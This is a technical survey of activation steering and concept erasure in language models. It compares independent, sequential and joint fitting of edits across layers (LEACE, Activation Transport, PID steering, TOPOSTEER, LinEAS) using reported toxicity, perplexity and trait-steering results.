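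To test the account, the researchers gave models prompts with two matched answers, one showing the target concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, a proxy for the model's ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose steering changes the two probabilities from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.009 and 0.001. Preference increases because the ratio rises from 3 to 9, but utility drops because the combined probability falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

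The group steered two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen 2.5 7B at layer 14. Preference rose roughly linearly at low strengths and then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides. Formulas derived from an assumed decline in validity fitted these curves closely, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism because the group did not measure that decline at later layers. The utility score also falls if the model moves probability to a third answer that is just as good.

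*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that distance from the manifold matters. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, the average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop in calendar order. When the researchers moved activations from one day's average to another's around the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved them in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

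Both paths have the same endpoints, and the straight one is shorter, so the size of the edit cannot explain the difference. A full-strength difference-of-means vector ends at the target average, which is back on the loop. A second, independently fitted edit that pushes the activation further in the same direction may take it off the loop again. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded only the model's outputs, so their experiment does not show what the later layers received.

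### Recovery in later layers

Later layers also undo some changes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream as models process ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear between non-adjacent layers.

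The group tested whether a layer responds directly to the one before it by rescaling the earlier layer's addition before it reached the next layer. When they doubled the addition, the next layer's own addition opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the missing direction. Patrawala and colleagues connect this to earlier work on self-repair by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda, who found that later components compensated when earlier ones were disabled, but caution that the two effects may have different causes.

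The next layer corrects changes along only some directions. Using a linear approximation of that layer, the group studied the fifty directions in which the previous layer's addition was strongest, which together account for at least 15% of its variance. Where correction occurred, the next layer almost completely cancelled changes along many of these directions (a gain near 0) and amplified changes along others by about half (a gain near 1.5). The group suggests steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel. This should make a steering vector more effective, but more of its shift would also reach later components.

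*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that vectors at Qwen's layers 23 and 24 raised average accuracy only to about 21%, compared with 35.5% for the vector at layer 22. The loss occurred at a single step, where layer 25 normalises its input, and a vector inserted just after that step largely closed the gap.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for recovery over more layers in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They made artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones and fed them into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Natural activations usually grow a little in length at each layer. The artificial ones shrank at many layers, and at the best layer this difference distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of at least 0.965. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at nearly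 the natural rate. They conclude that the layers draw unusual activations into basins, which are regions where nearby activations move closer together.

An edited activation can return to a natural region but not to where it would have been without the edit. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for compliant responses and another for refusals. They asked the model a harmless question and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for the following tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too, though this must be partly because the model had already begun writing a refusal.

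If activations have basins, they would drift back toward their clean values after a small edit, and a later component would work as intended. After a successful larger edit, they would settle among the natural activations of a different behaviour. The component may still work then if its calibration data included that behaviour, but it may not if it was calibrated only on compliant replies.

### How large an edit later layers can absorb

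There is a fair amount of evidence that small changes fade. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, though the output is highly sensitive to them at the boundaries. The regions became more distinct in larger models and with more training. A 2025 post, *Activation plateaus*, describes the same pattern. When an activation is moved gradually from its value on one text to its value on another, the later layers change little for most of the way and then change abruptly.

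Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how the width of these plateaus depends on direction. They rotated activations at an early layer, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the change at the second-to-last layer. In Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means directions for concepts such as wealth and gender had more effect than random directions at the same angle. Across six models, mixtures of two concept directions had to go further than either one alone to produce the same effect. An even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger, according to the fitted curves, so mixing two concepts weakens an edit's effect only slightly.

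An earlier *Interim research report* also found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes toward real activations than to changes in random directions, but one of its authors later doubted the result because of problems with the baseline. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter control, averaging the differences between randomly paired activations. Changes along these mixed directions needed almost no extra size to have the same effect. They note that plateaus may reflect general robustness rather than a dedicated error-correcting mechanism.

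The edit size at which recovery ends varies. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions changed the model's output probabilities up to 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. Rotating activations by 20 to 30 degrees at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, which moves them by 35% to 52% of their length, was enough to make the model's text mention women or poverty. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer's correction began to weaken once they amplified the previous layer's addition more than twofold.

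The edit size needed also varies between inputs. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, using either one tuned strength for all activations or a separate strength for each, chosen to move it into the Chinese basin. On web text, the share of Chinese tokens was 74.8% with the tuned strength and 77.9% with the individual ones. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a fixed vector moves some activations too far and others not far enough, even without other edits.

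One early result suggests that a first edit might make later layers more sensitive to a second. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations built from the features that a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, finds in real ones. The artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. If steered activations also lack them, a later edit would affect subsequent layers more than its developer saw in the clean model. However, the study did not test steered activations, and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

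### Whether later layers use the edited value

An edit may change a model's answer without giving later layers a value they can compute with. To test for this, Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal record of one written state at layer 12 and left the text unchanged. Under two different sets of rules, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so later layers were using the edited value as the current state.

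The large steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested on word tasks behaved differently. They built these vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with correct worked examples. As a reference, they ran prompts with scrambled examples and replaced the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer with the activation from a correct prompt. The steering vectors produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer alone had almost no effect, possibly because later layers still received information about the scrambled examples from earlier tokens.

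The group also added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, so it seems to depend on the displacement remaining in the residual stream through much of the model. A detector in those layers would pick up the displacement itself, and a later eraser that happened to remove its direction could undo the first edit. The edits to the state record are probably less of a problem, because they imitate the difference between two states that the model produces naturally. Shih and colleagues did not install a second component in either experiment.

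### Why a measured shift does not establish harm

An edit often works by shifting activations at later layers. A vector trained at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed the activations at every later layer and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.0%. A classifier might easily recognise such activations as edited, but that would not mean the later layers processed them badly.

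Whether an edit degrades a component fitted on clean activations also depends on what the component reads and how much error it can tolerate. Cosine similarity and distance don't measure either of these.

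## Comparisons of clean fitting with layer-by-layer refitting

Three papers compare clean fitting with layer-by-layer refitting for steering vectors. Their results for refitting range from no consistent benefit to toxicity falling by more than a third. The papers also refit in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

*LEACE* warns against fitting erasers independently. The rescaling step in the LEACE formula depends on how all the coordinates vary together, so a change in the data can make an eraser do needless damage even when it still hides the concept.

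In an example from the paper, the first coordinate of an activation is +1 or −1 at random, the label is also +1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate carries information about the label. Setting it to zero hides the label but moves activations by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from the first and reduces the distance to 1.

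If an upstream edit removes the first coordinate's contribution from the second, the second equals the label. The old eraser still removes the label, but it also adds a copy of the first coordinate to the second, which should no longer contain one. It moves activations by a mean squared distance of 2, whereas a refitted eraser would move them by only 1.

To erase a concept from every layer, *LEACE* uses a sequential procedure, concept scrubbing:

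1. Compute the inputs to the first layer for a large sample of text, with a label for each token.
2. Fit an eraser to those inputs and labels, and store it.
3. Apply the eraser to the same inputs.
4. Run the layer on the erased inputs to get the inputs to the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They used about 4.2 million tokens for fitting and about the same number for evaluation. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions at every layer left the loss at 0.69.

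The researchers also scrubbed the models with SAL, an older eraser that deletes the label's directions without adjusting for correlations between coordinates. SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency alone. The researchers fitted both erasers with the sequential procedure, so the difference between 1.73 and 3.24 comes from the form of the eraser rather than how it was fitted.

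*LEACE* does not report results for the independently fitted stack that it warns against. It compares only the unedited model, random erasure and the two scrubbed versions. Loss alone would not have shown which fitting method is better, because an independently fitted stack might leave some part-of-speech information behind, which would lower the loss, or do more incidental damage, which would raise it. A proper test would also train a new classifier at each layer to check whether it could recover the concept.

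Even with sequential fitting, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed in early experiments. LEACE can cause this because it fills in erased coordinates using other coordinates, which can lengthen an activation. SAL only deletes, so it never caused this growth. The researchers solved the problem by checking whether each eraser would increase the total variance of the activations and, if so, blending it with SAL just enough to prevent the increase. The blend still removes the concept completely, in the linear sense. In an independently fitted stack, the same check would use the variance of clean activations, so it might not catch growth caused by combining the erasers.

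### Does an erased concept come back?

Scrubbing every layer makes sense if later layers can recover a concept after an early eraser has removed it, as the theory allows. *LEACE* contains indirect evidence on this from BERT, a small model that predicts missing words. The researchers erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run normally. The effect on the model's predictions was only mild until layer 8 and was largest at layer 11.

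The researchers conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. But the result would look much the same if later layers rebuilt the information from neighbouring words, since an earlier erasure leaves more layers in which to rebuild it. The researchers measured the model's predictions, not whether the concept had become readable again, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

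The scrubbing experiments have a similar ambiguity. Each eraser acts just after the normalisation step at the start of a layer. In the usual design of these models, the residual stream bypasses that step, so the eraser changes the layer's input but not what the stream carries forward. A later eraser may therefore remove some information that never left the stream.

*LEACE* includes one comparison of a classifier fitted on clean data with one refitted on edited data, although no layers separate the classifier from the edit. The linear classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's final representations of short biographies. Erasing gender from those representations lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting it on the erased data raised accuracy to 78.1%.

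Refitting also made the classifier less fair. The typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the erasure, but refitting raised it to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. A developer who refits a component to recover accuracy should therefore check that the upstream edit still has its intended effect.

### Activation Transport: small gains

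Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, compared clean fitting with layer-by-layer refitting for steering. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), treats each coordinate of an activation separately and replaces its value a with ωa + β. Mean-AcT sets ω to 1 and β to the target mean minus the source mean, so it adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector. Linear-AcT also fits ω, so it can scale the source values to match the spread of the target values.

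To fit the slope, the researchers sort the source and target values, pair them in order and draw the best straight line through the pairs:

ω = Σãb̃ / Σã², β = m_b − ωm_a.

Here ã and b̃ are the sorted source and target values minus their means, m_a and m_b. (The denominator in the paper is b̃², but minimising the paper's stated squared error gives ã².) For source values of 1, 2 and 3 and target values of 2, 4 and 6, Mean-AcT adds 2 to each source value and gets 3, 4 and 5. Linear-AcT doubles each source value and matches the target exactly.

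Users can set a strength between 0 and 1, which moves each value that fraction of the way to its fully edited value. When reducing toxicity, the edit does not change values outside the range of the source data. This may limit overshoot in a clean-fitted stack, because a coordinate that edits at earlier layers have already pushed beyond that range is not moved further.

Rodríguez and colleagues use the word "causal" for sequential fitting and "simultaneous" for independent fitting. If C_ℓ and D_ℓ are the source and target activations at layer ℓ, T_ℓ the fitted edit and f_ℓ the layer's computation, their sequential procedure is

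C_{ℓ+1} = f_ℓ(T_ℓ(C_ℓ)), D_{ℓ+1} = f_ℓ(T_ℓ(D_ℓ)).

They fit the next edit to C_{ℓ+1} and D_{ℓ+1}. Both groups of examples therefore pass through every earlier edit.

For the test, the models continued 1,000 prompts known to elicit toxic text. A classifier and another language model, acting as judge, rated the continuations. The judge rated 13.25% of the continuations from the unedited Gemma2-2B as toxic, and 15.00% of those from the unedited Llama3-8B. The table shows the judge's ratings after editing, with the spread over five runs, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

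| Model and edited part | Method | Toxicity, independent | Toxicity, sequential | Perplexity, independent | Perplexity, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention | Mean-AcT | 5.60% ± 1.01 | 5.14% ± 0.50 | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention | Linear-AcT | 5.75% ± 0.90 | 5.06% ± 0.63 | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalisation | Mean-AcT | 4.47% ± 0.65 | 4.10% ± 0.41 | 14.11 | 14.21 |
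| Gemma2-2B, normalisation | Linear-AcT | 4.40% ± 0.39 | 4.14% ± 0.55 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | Mean-AcT | 6.73% ± 1.13 | 5.60% ± 0.34 | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | Linear-AcT | 6.55% ± 0.75 | 6.68% ± 0.81 | 9.38 | 9.56 |

Sequential fitting lowered judged toxicity in five of the six comparisons. The largest fall was 1.13 points, for Mean-AcT on Llama3-8B. If the spreads are standard deviations, that fall is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from five runs. The fall of 0.46 points for Mean-AcT on Gemma's attention layers is smaller than its standard error.

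The classifier recorded lower toxicity with sequential fitting in all six cases, but only by 0.02 to 0.09 points. In most cases, this difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. The consistent direction suggests a real benefit, but the comparisons share models and methods, so they aren't independent.

Perplexity was 0.10 to 0.25 higher with sequential fitting in all six comparisons. This is hard to explain if the independently fitted edits were simply pushing activations too far, because refitting should then have weakened the edits and left the text at least as fluent. Instead, the refitted stacks resemble slightly stronger edits, with less toxicity and slightly worse predictions. Comparing both versions at the same perplexity would show whether refitting offers a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity or just a different point on the same trade-off. In one comparison,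 Linear-AcT on Gemma's normalisation layers, the edit strength also differed, at 0.9 for the independent version and 1.0 for the sequential version.

AcT's choice of where to edit may also keep the benefit of refitting small. It edits the attention outputs, or in Gemma the normalisation outputs, that a layer is about to add to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. Suppose two successive components each contribute 1 less for source examples than for target examples, and the first component's shortfall causes half of the second's. Clean-fitted edits add 1 to each output. After the first edit, the second component falls short by only 0.5, so the two edits together overshoot by 0.5.

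If the edits were in the residual stream instead, the clean vectors would be 1 and 2, because the stream accumulates both shortfalls. The first edit would again leave a shortfall of 0.5 after the second component, but the second vector would add 2, overshooting by 1.5. Independent fitting should therefore cause less trouble for edits to component outputs than for edits to the stream.

### PID Steering: larger gains

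In their control-theory paper, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues used much the same setup, averaged the results over ten runs, and found a much larger benefit for Mean-AcT.

| Model | Method | Toxicity, independent | Toxicity, sequential | Perplexity, independent | Perplexity, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | 5.20% ± 0.42 | 3.23% ± 0.44 | 14.53 | 14.92 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 5.37% ± 0.80 | 4.13% ± 0.89 | 14.75 | 14.98 |
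| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | 6.56% ± 0.54 | 5.09% ± 0.64 | 9.36 | 9.83 |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 6.55% ± 0.21 | 6.47% ± 0.38 | 9.35 | 9.48 |

The drops for Mean-AcT, 1.97 points on Gemma and 1.47 on Llama, are several times larger than run-to-run variation would explain. A second, larger judge model also rated the sequential versions as less toxic. Linear-AcT improved clearly on Gemma according to both judges, though its score from the toxicity classifier was slightly worse. It hardly changed on Llama. Perplexity rose again in every comparison.

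The two papers report different results even for methods with the same name. Sequential Mean-AcT on Gemma had a judged toxicity of 3.23% in the tests by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, but 4.10% or 5.14% in those by Rodríguez and colleagues, depending on which part of the model was edited. The choice of part can matter more than refitting. In the results of Rodríguez and colleagues, moving the independently fitted Mean-AcT from attention to normalisation outputs lowered toxicity by 1.13 points, while refitting lowered it by 0.46 and 0.37 points at those two places, respectively. The results table of Nguyen, Vu and colleagues does not list the edited parts, so a difference in placement could have contributed to the large gains.

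The group then added its integral and derivative terms to sequential Mean-AcT. If r(k) is the gap between target and source means when activations reach layer k, the edit becomes

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i[r(1) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d[r(k) − r(k−1)].

Each of the three constants sets the weight of one term. The proportional term corrects the current gap, as an ordinary steering vector does. The integral term adds a share of the earlier gaps, and the derivative term reduces the edit when the gap is shrinking, to prevent overshoot.

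In the earlier one-dimensional example with a gain of 1 and a disturbance of 0.2, full-strength proportional edits leave a gap of 0.2 on arrival at every layer after the first. With K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and no derivative term, the gaps on arrival at the first five layers are 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.07, and they continue toward zero. Each edit after the first goes slightly past the target at its own layer, which offsets the disturbance that the next layer adds.

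The integral term relies on refitting. With clean vectors, the recorded gaps do not shrink after earlier edits, so the term adds up shortfalls that those edits have already corrected. In the three-layer example, the third clean vector was already too large at 1.4, and an integral weight of 0.1 would raise it to 1.62. The paper still defines PID Steering for both clean and refitted vectors.

PID-AcT lowered judged toxicity further, to 2.90% on Gemma and 4.36% on Llama. On Gemma, refitting accounts for 1.97 points of the improvement over independent Mean-AcT, and PID-AcT's extra terms account for 0.33, which is within the variation between runs. On Llama, refitting accounts for 1.47 points and the extra terms for 0.73. PID-AcT has three constants to choose, so some of its advantage may come from tuning them.

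The group also directly measured how much of the initial gap remained, in its original direction, as activations passed through the layers of Qwen2.5-3B and a 150-layer network with random weights. Proportional edits reduced the remaining gap but left it at a steady level. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. These measurements support the predicted behaviour of refitted edits, but they did not include a stack of clean vectors.

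### TOPOSTEER: no consistent gain

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues compared the two approaches while testing their method for choosing layers. They take about 700 pairs of examples, standardise the coordinates of the activations, and subtract one activation from the other in each pair. Each layer's score is the length of the shortest tree of straight lines that connects all the resulting points. A high score means the differences vary widely between pairs.

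In the "simultaneous" version, the method picks the layers with the highest scores and adds clean difference-of-means vectors at all of them. In the "sequential" version, it adds one vector, runs all the examples through the edited model, recalculates every vector and score, and picks the best remaining layer. The researchers tested stacks of up to three layers on five models and six personality traits. They measured the probability the model gave to whichever answer, yes or no, matched the trait.

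| Model | Two layers, simultaneous | Two layers, sequential | Three layers, simultaneous | Three layers, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.38% | 80.41% | 80.49% | 78.13% |
| Llama 8B | 84.26% | 84.11% | 85.91% | 85.58% |
| Qwen 3B | 60.90% | 61.63% | 61.07% | 61.22% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.85% | 85.78% | 85.88% | 85.66% |
| Qwen 32B | 83.91% | 83.53% | 83.66% | 83.33% |

The sequential version did worse in eight of these ten comparisons, usually by less than half a point. The researchers also tested a variant of their score, two rival scores and random selection. Across all five methods, the sequential version did worse in 32 of 50 comparisons, with an average loss of about 0.35 points. The results table has no spreads, and each trait had only 100 test examples, so the small average loss may be noise. But the table shows no sign of gains like those for Mean-AcT in the PID experiments.

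In one case, refitting only slightly reduced the loss from adding a layer. With LayerNavigator, one of the rival scores, adding a third layer in Llama 3B lowered the probability of the matching answer from 81.38% to 75.12% in the simultaneous stack and from 80.61% to 75.17% in the sequential one. If independent fitting had caused the drop, refitting should have reduced it more, unless the procedure refitted the vectors in a way that could not help.

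The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of refitting the vectors, because the sequential version can choose different layers too. Overshooting the target activations may improve the score, since pushing harder toward a trait can keep raising the probability of the matching answer after the activations have passed their target.

The sequential version can also add a new vector below an existing one, which puts the existing one out of date. Refitting can change a new vector only if there is already an edit below it; otherwise, it gives the clean vector again. So when the method picks its layers from the top down, the sequential stack is identical to an independently fitted stack at the same layers.

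### Which examples pass through the edits

The three papers also differ in which examples they edit while refitting. Rodríguez and colleagues' sequential definition passes both source and target examples through the earlier edits. TOPOSTEER appears to do the same, since it repeats its whole extraction pass through the edited model. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues edit only the source examples and compare them with clean target examples. They attribute this procedure to Mean-AcT, although the paper that introduced Mean-AcT defines it differently.

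The difference matters a great deal in a linear model. The error equation describes edits to the source alone: a vector v turns a gap e into A(e − v) + w at the next layer, which is just the disturbance w when v equals e. Editing both groups gives

A[(target mean + v) − (source mean + v)] + w = Ae + w.

Both means have moved by the same amount, so the gap between them is the same as in the unedited model, and refitting returns the clean vector. The table applies this to the three-layer example with a gain of 1.

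| Examples edited during fitting | Vector at layer 1 | Vector at layer 2 | Vector at layer 3 | Overshoot after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent fitting) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Source only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Source and target | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The layer scores in TOPOSTEER would not change either, because they depend only on differences between paired activations. In a linear model, its sequential version would choose the same layers and vectors as its simultaneous version. Real layers are not linear, so refitting with both groups still has some effect. For example, if a vector makes all activations longer, the next normalisation step shrinks the gap between the groups. Refitting therefore corrects for how the layers respond to shifted activations, but it does not deduct the progress that earlier edits have already made.

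The outcome also depends on the type of edit. If an edit multiplies activations by a matrix M and adds a constant, applying it to both groups changes the gap e between them to Me. For a fixed steering vector, M is the identity matrix, so the gap stays the same. For an eraser, Me is zero, so concept scrubbing can pass all its examples through the edits and still record a real change. Linear-AcT multiplies each coordinate of the gap by that coordinate's slope ω, so refitting with both groups makes later corrections smaller where ω is below 1 and larger where it is above 1.

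This may explain why the three papers disagree, though none of them tests this explanation. The two procedures that edit both groups produced small gains or none, while the one that edits only the source produced large gains for Mean-AcT. The explanation relies on the published descriptions of the procedures, which may differ from the code used in the experiments. If Nguyen, Vu and colleagues reused the original AcT code for their sequential Mean-AcT results, those results came from editing both groups, and the explanation fails.

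The explanation also does not account for some results. Source-only refitting should have helped Linear-AcT on Llama, but toxicity fell by only 0.08 points. It should also have made the combined edit weaker, as in the table, where the vectors add up to 1.4 instead of 3.6. Yet Mean-AcT became more effective and perplexity rose. One possibility, which nobody has measured in these experiments, is that clean vectors repeat the same main correction at each layer, while refitted vectors correct the differences that remain in other directions. Together, the refitted vectors could then remove more of the toxic behaviour while disturbing more of the model's other computations.

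Which examples to pass through the upstream edits depends on the purpose. Source-only fitting passes only the source examples through them. The clean target examples then give each vector a fixed goal, the activations the model naturally produces for good text, but the fit ignores how the edits change inputs that were already good. For a detector or an eraser, developers should normally pass both groups through the edits, because the component will receive edited inputs of both kinds.

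Researchers could test the explanation by fitting the same stack in three ways: on clean activations, with only the source edited, and with both groups edited. They would need to keep the model and layers fixed and compare toxicity at equal perplexity. They should also report the length of each vector, since the linear account predicts that later vectors shrink sharply only when the source alone is edited.

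### The cost of sequential fitting

Sequential fitting takes more computing resources than independent fitting, but far fewer than retraining a model. Concept scrubbing can store the activations of every token and carry them from one layer to the next, which took up to 500 gigabytes in the *LEACE* experiments. It can instead recompute the activations from the first layer each time it fits a new one. In a model with 32 layers, that means running 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 layers for each text instead of 32.

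Steering needs less data. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that sequential fitting doubles the computation needed to collect activations, because each layer has to run once to fit its edit and again to apply it. TOPOSTEER needs one pass through the examples for each edited layer, so three edited layers take three passes. The finished edits take the same amount of computation to run however the developer fitted them. At a fixed strength, the developer can merge a Linear-AcT edit into the linear layer before it, so that the edit adds no computation.

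Maintaining sequentially fitted edits may take more work than fitting them initially. Each edit is calibrated for a particular set of upstream edits, so a developer who removes or retunes one has to refit every later edit. AcT's adjustable strength creates the same problem. Its sequential fitting applies every earlier edit at full strength while fitting the later ones. If a user then sets the strength to 0.5, the earlier edits move the activations only part of the way, and the later edits receive activations that differ from those they were fitted on.

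## Experiments with joint fitting across layers

Joint fitting can adapt early and late edits to each other, whereas sequential fitting can only adapt late edits to early ones. The main example is LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), which Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues at Apple introduced in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (2025). Several of them had also worked on Activation Transport.

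### One loss for all the layers

LinEAS makes the same kind of edit as Linear-AcT, with a slope and a constant for each coordinate of the activation z at each edited layer ℓ:

T_ℓ(z) = ω_ℓ ⊙ z + b_ℓ,

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The model's own layers stay frozen. As in source-only refitting, source examples, such as toxic sentences, pass through all the edits, while target examples run through the unedited model.

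Training minimises the total mismatch between the two groups across all edited layers:

C = Σ_ℓ Δ(U_ℓ, V_ℓ), with Δ(U, V) = (1/n) Σ_j ‖ũ_j − ṽ_j‖².

Here U_ℓ holds the edited source activations at layer ℓ, V_ℓ holds the clean target activations, and n is the number of examples in each group. For each coordinate j, ũ_j and ṽ_j are the two groups' values sorted in increasing order. Each term is a squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared movement that turns one set of values into the other. For source values of 1, 4 and 2 and target values of 5, 2 and 3, sorting gives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 5), so the squared distance is 1.

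Because of the sorting, the method doesn't need matched pairs of prompts. It also ignores relations between coordinates. For example, the set {(0, 0), (1, 1)} has zero distance from {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, although the coordinates rise together in the first set and move in opposite directions in the second. Maiorca, a co-author of the final version of the LinEAS paper, reports in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) that this simple distance worked better than a multivariate alternative, which is harder to estimate from a few dozen examples.

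Each training step runs a batch of source examples through the edited model, adds up the mismatches, and computes the gradient of the total with respect to each slope and constant. The gradient for an edit at layer 3 therefore includes its effects on every later edited layer, whereas a sequential fit at layer 3 uses only the mismatch at that layer.

### When looking ahead helps

In the earlier three-layer example with a gain of 1, source-only sequential fitting closes the gap at every layer, so the total mismatch is zero and joint fitting cannot reduce it. Joint fitting helps only if some layer's own edit can't close the gap at that layer.

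Suppose the developer may edit only layer 1, where the gap is 1, but wants the activations to match at layers 1 and 2. Layer 2 adds 0.2 to the gap. A local fit gives an edit of 1, which leaves gaps of 0 and 0.2 and a total squared error of 0.04. A joint fit gives an edit of 1.1, which overshoots by 0.1 at layer 1 but reduces the gap at layer 2 to 0.1, so the total squared error falls to 0.02.

In practice, edits often leave some error. For example, a coordinate-wise edit can't correct relations between coordinates, and later layers may amplify the remaining error. Joint fitting can accept more error at one layer to reduce it at another, but the result depends on how the loss weights each layer's error. LinEAS adds squared distances without rescaling them, so layers with larger activations contribute more to the loss.

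### Toxicity with 32 examples of each kind

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted edits to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic online comments and tested four models on 1,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Unedited | Linear-AcT, attention outputs | LinEAS, attention outputs | Linear-AcT, normalisation outputs | LinEAS, normalisation outputs |
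|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% | 1.60% | 2.10% | 1.35% | 0.73% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 2.23% | 2.30% | 5.62% | 2.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.00% | 1.50% | 1.50% | 2.75% | 1.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.92% | 2.25% | 2.00% | 2.77% | 1.88% |

The paper's main comparison applies each method where it worked best overall, which was attention outputs for Linear-AcT and normalisation outputs for LinEAS. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT cut the number of toxic continuations per 1,000 prompts from 40 to 16, and LinEAS cut it to about 7. The two methods tied on DeepSeek-7B. LinEAS did slightly better on the Qwen models, though on the smaller one the difference was within the variation between runs. LinEAS reduced capability only modestly. On Gemma2-2B, perplexity was 15.46 with LinEAS and 14.78 with Linear-AcT, and MMLU was almost the same.

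LinEAS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all four models when both methods edited normalisation outputs. In that setting, Linear-AcT made DeepSeek-7B more toxic than it was without edits. When both methods edited attention outputs, LinEAS was not clearly better at reducing toxicity on these prompts.

This pattern fits the earlier argument that clean fitting should cause more trouble in the residual stream than in component outputs. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the edited normalisation step rescales the whole stream before the feedforward part of the layer receives it, so the gap there includes everything that earlier layers and edits contributed, whereas an attention output contains only one component's contribution. In Gemma, the edited normalisation steps act on component outputs, and Gemma is the only model on which Linear-AcT did better at the normalisation steps than at attention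 outputs.

The researchers did not test this explanation. They say their Linear-AcT baseline used default settings, so it is unclear whether they fitted its layers independently or sequentially. Gemma also has two such normalisation steps per layer, so LinEAS edited twice as many places as Linear-AcT in the main comparison.

Some results changed in the final version of the paper. Maiorca's thesis chapter, which restates that version, leaves out DeepSeek-7B and gives the same figures as the first version for Gemma2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity is now 2.72% with Linear-AcT and 1.95% with LinEAS. The gap also widened on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of 2,546 prompts written to provoke toxic replies, where toxicity rose from 16.04% to 21.64% with Linear-AcT and fell from 15.39% to 14.95% with LinEAS. The new Linear-AcT figures are close to the first version's figures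 for normalisation outputs, so a change in where the edits were applied may explain them, although the thesis still lists attention outputs.

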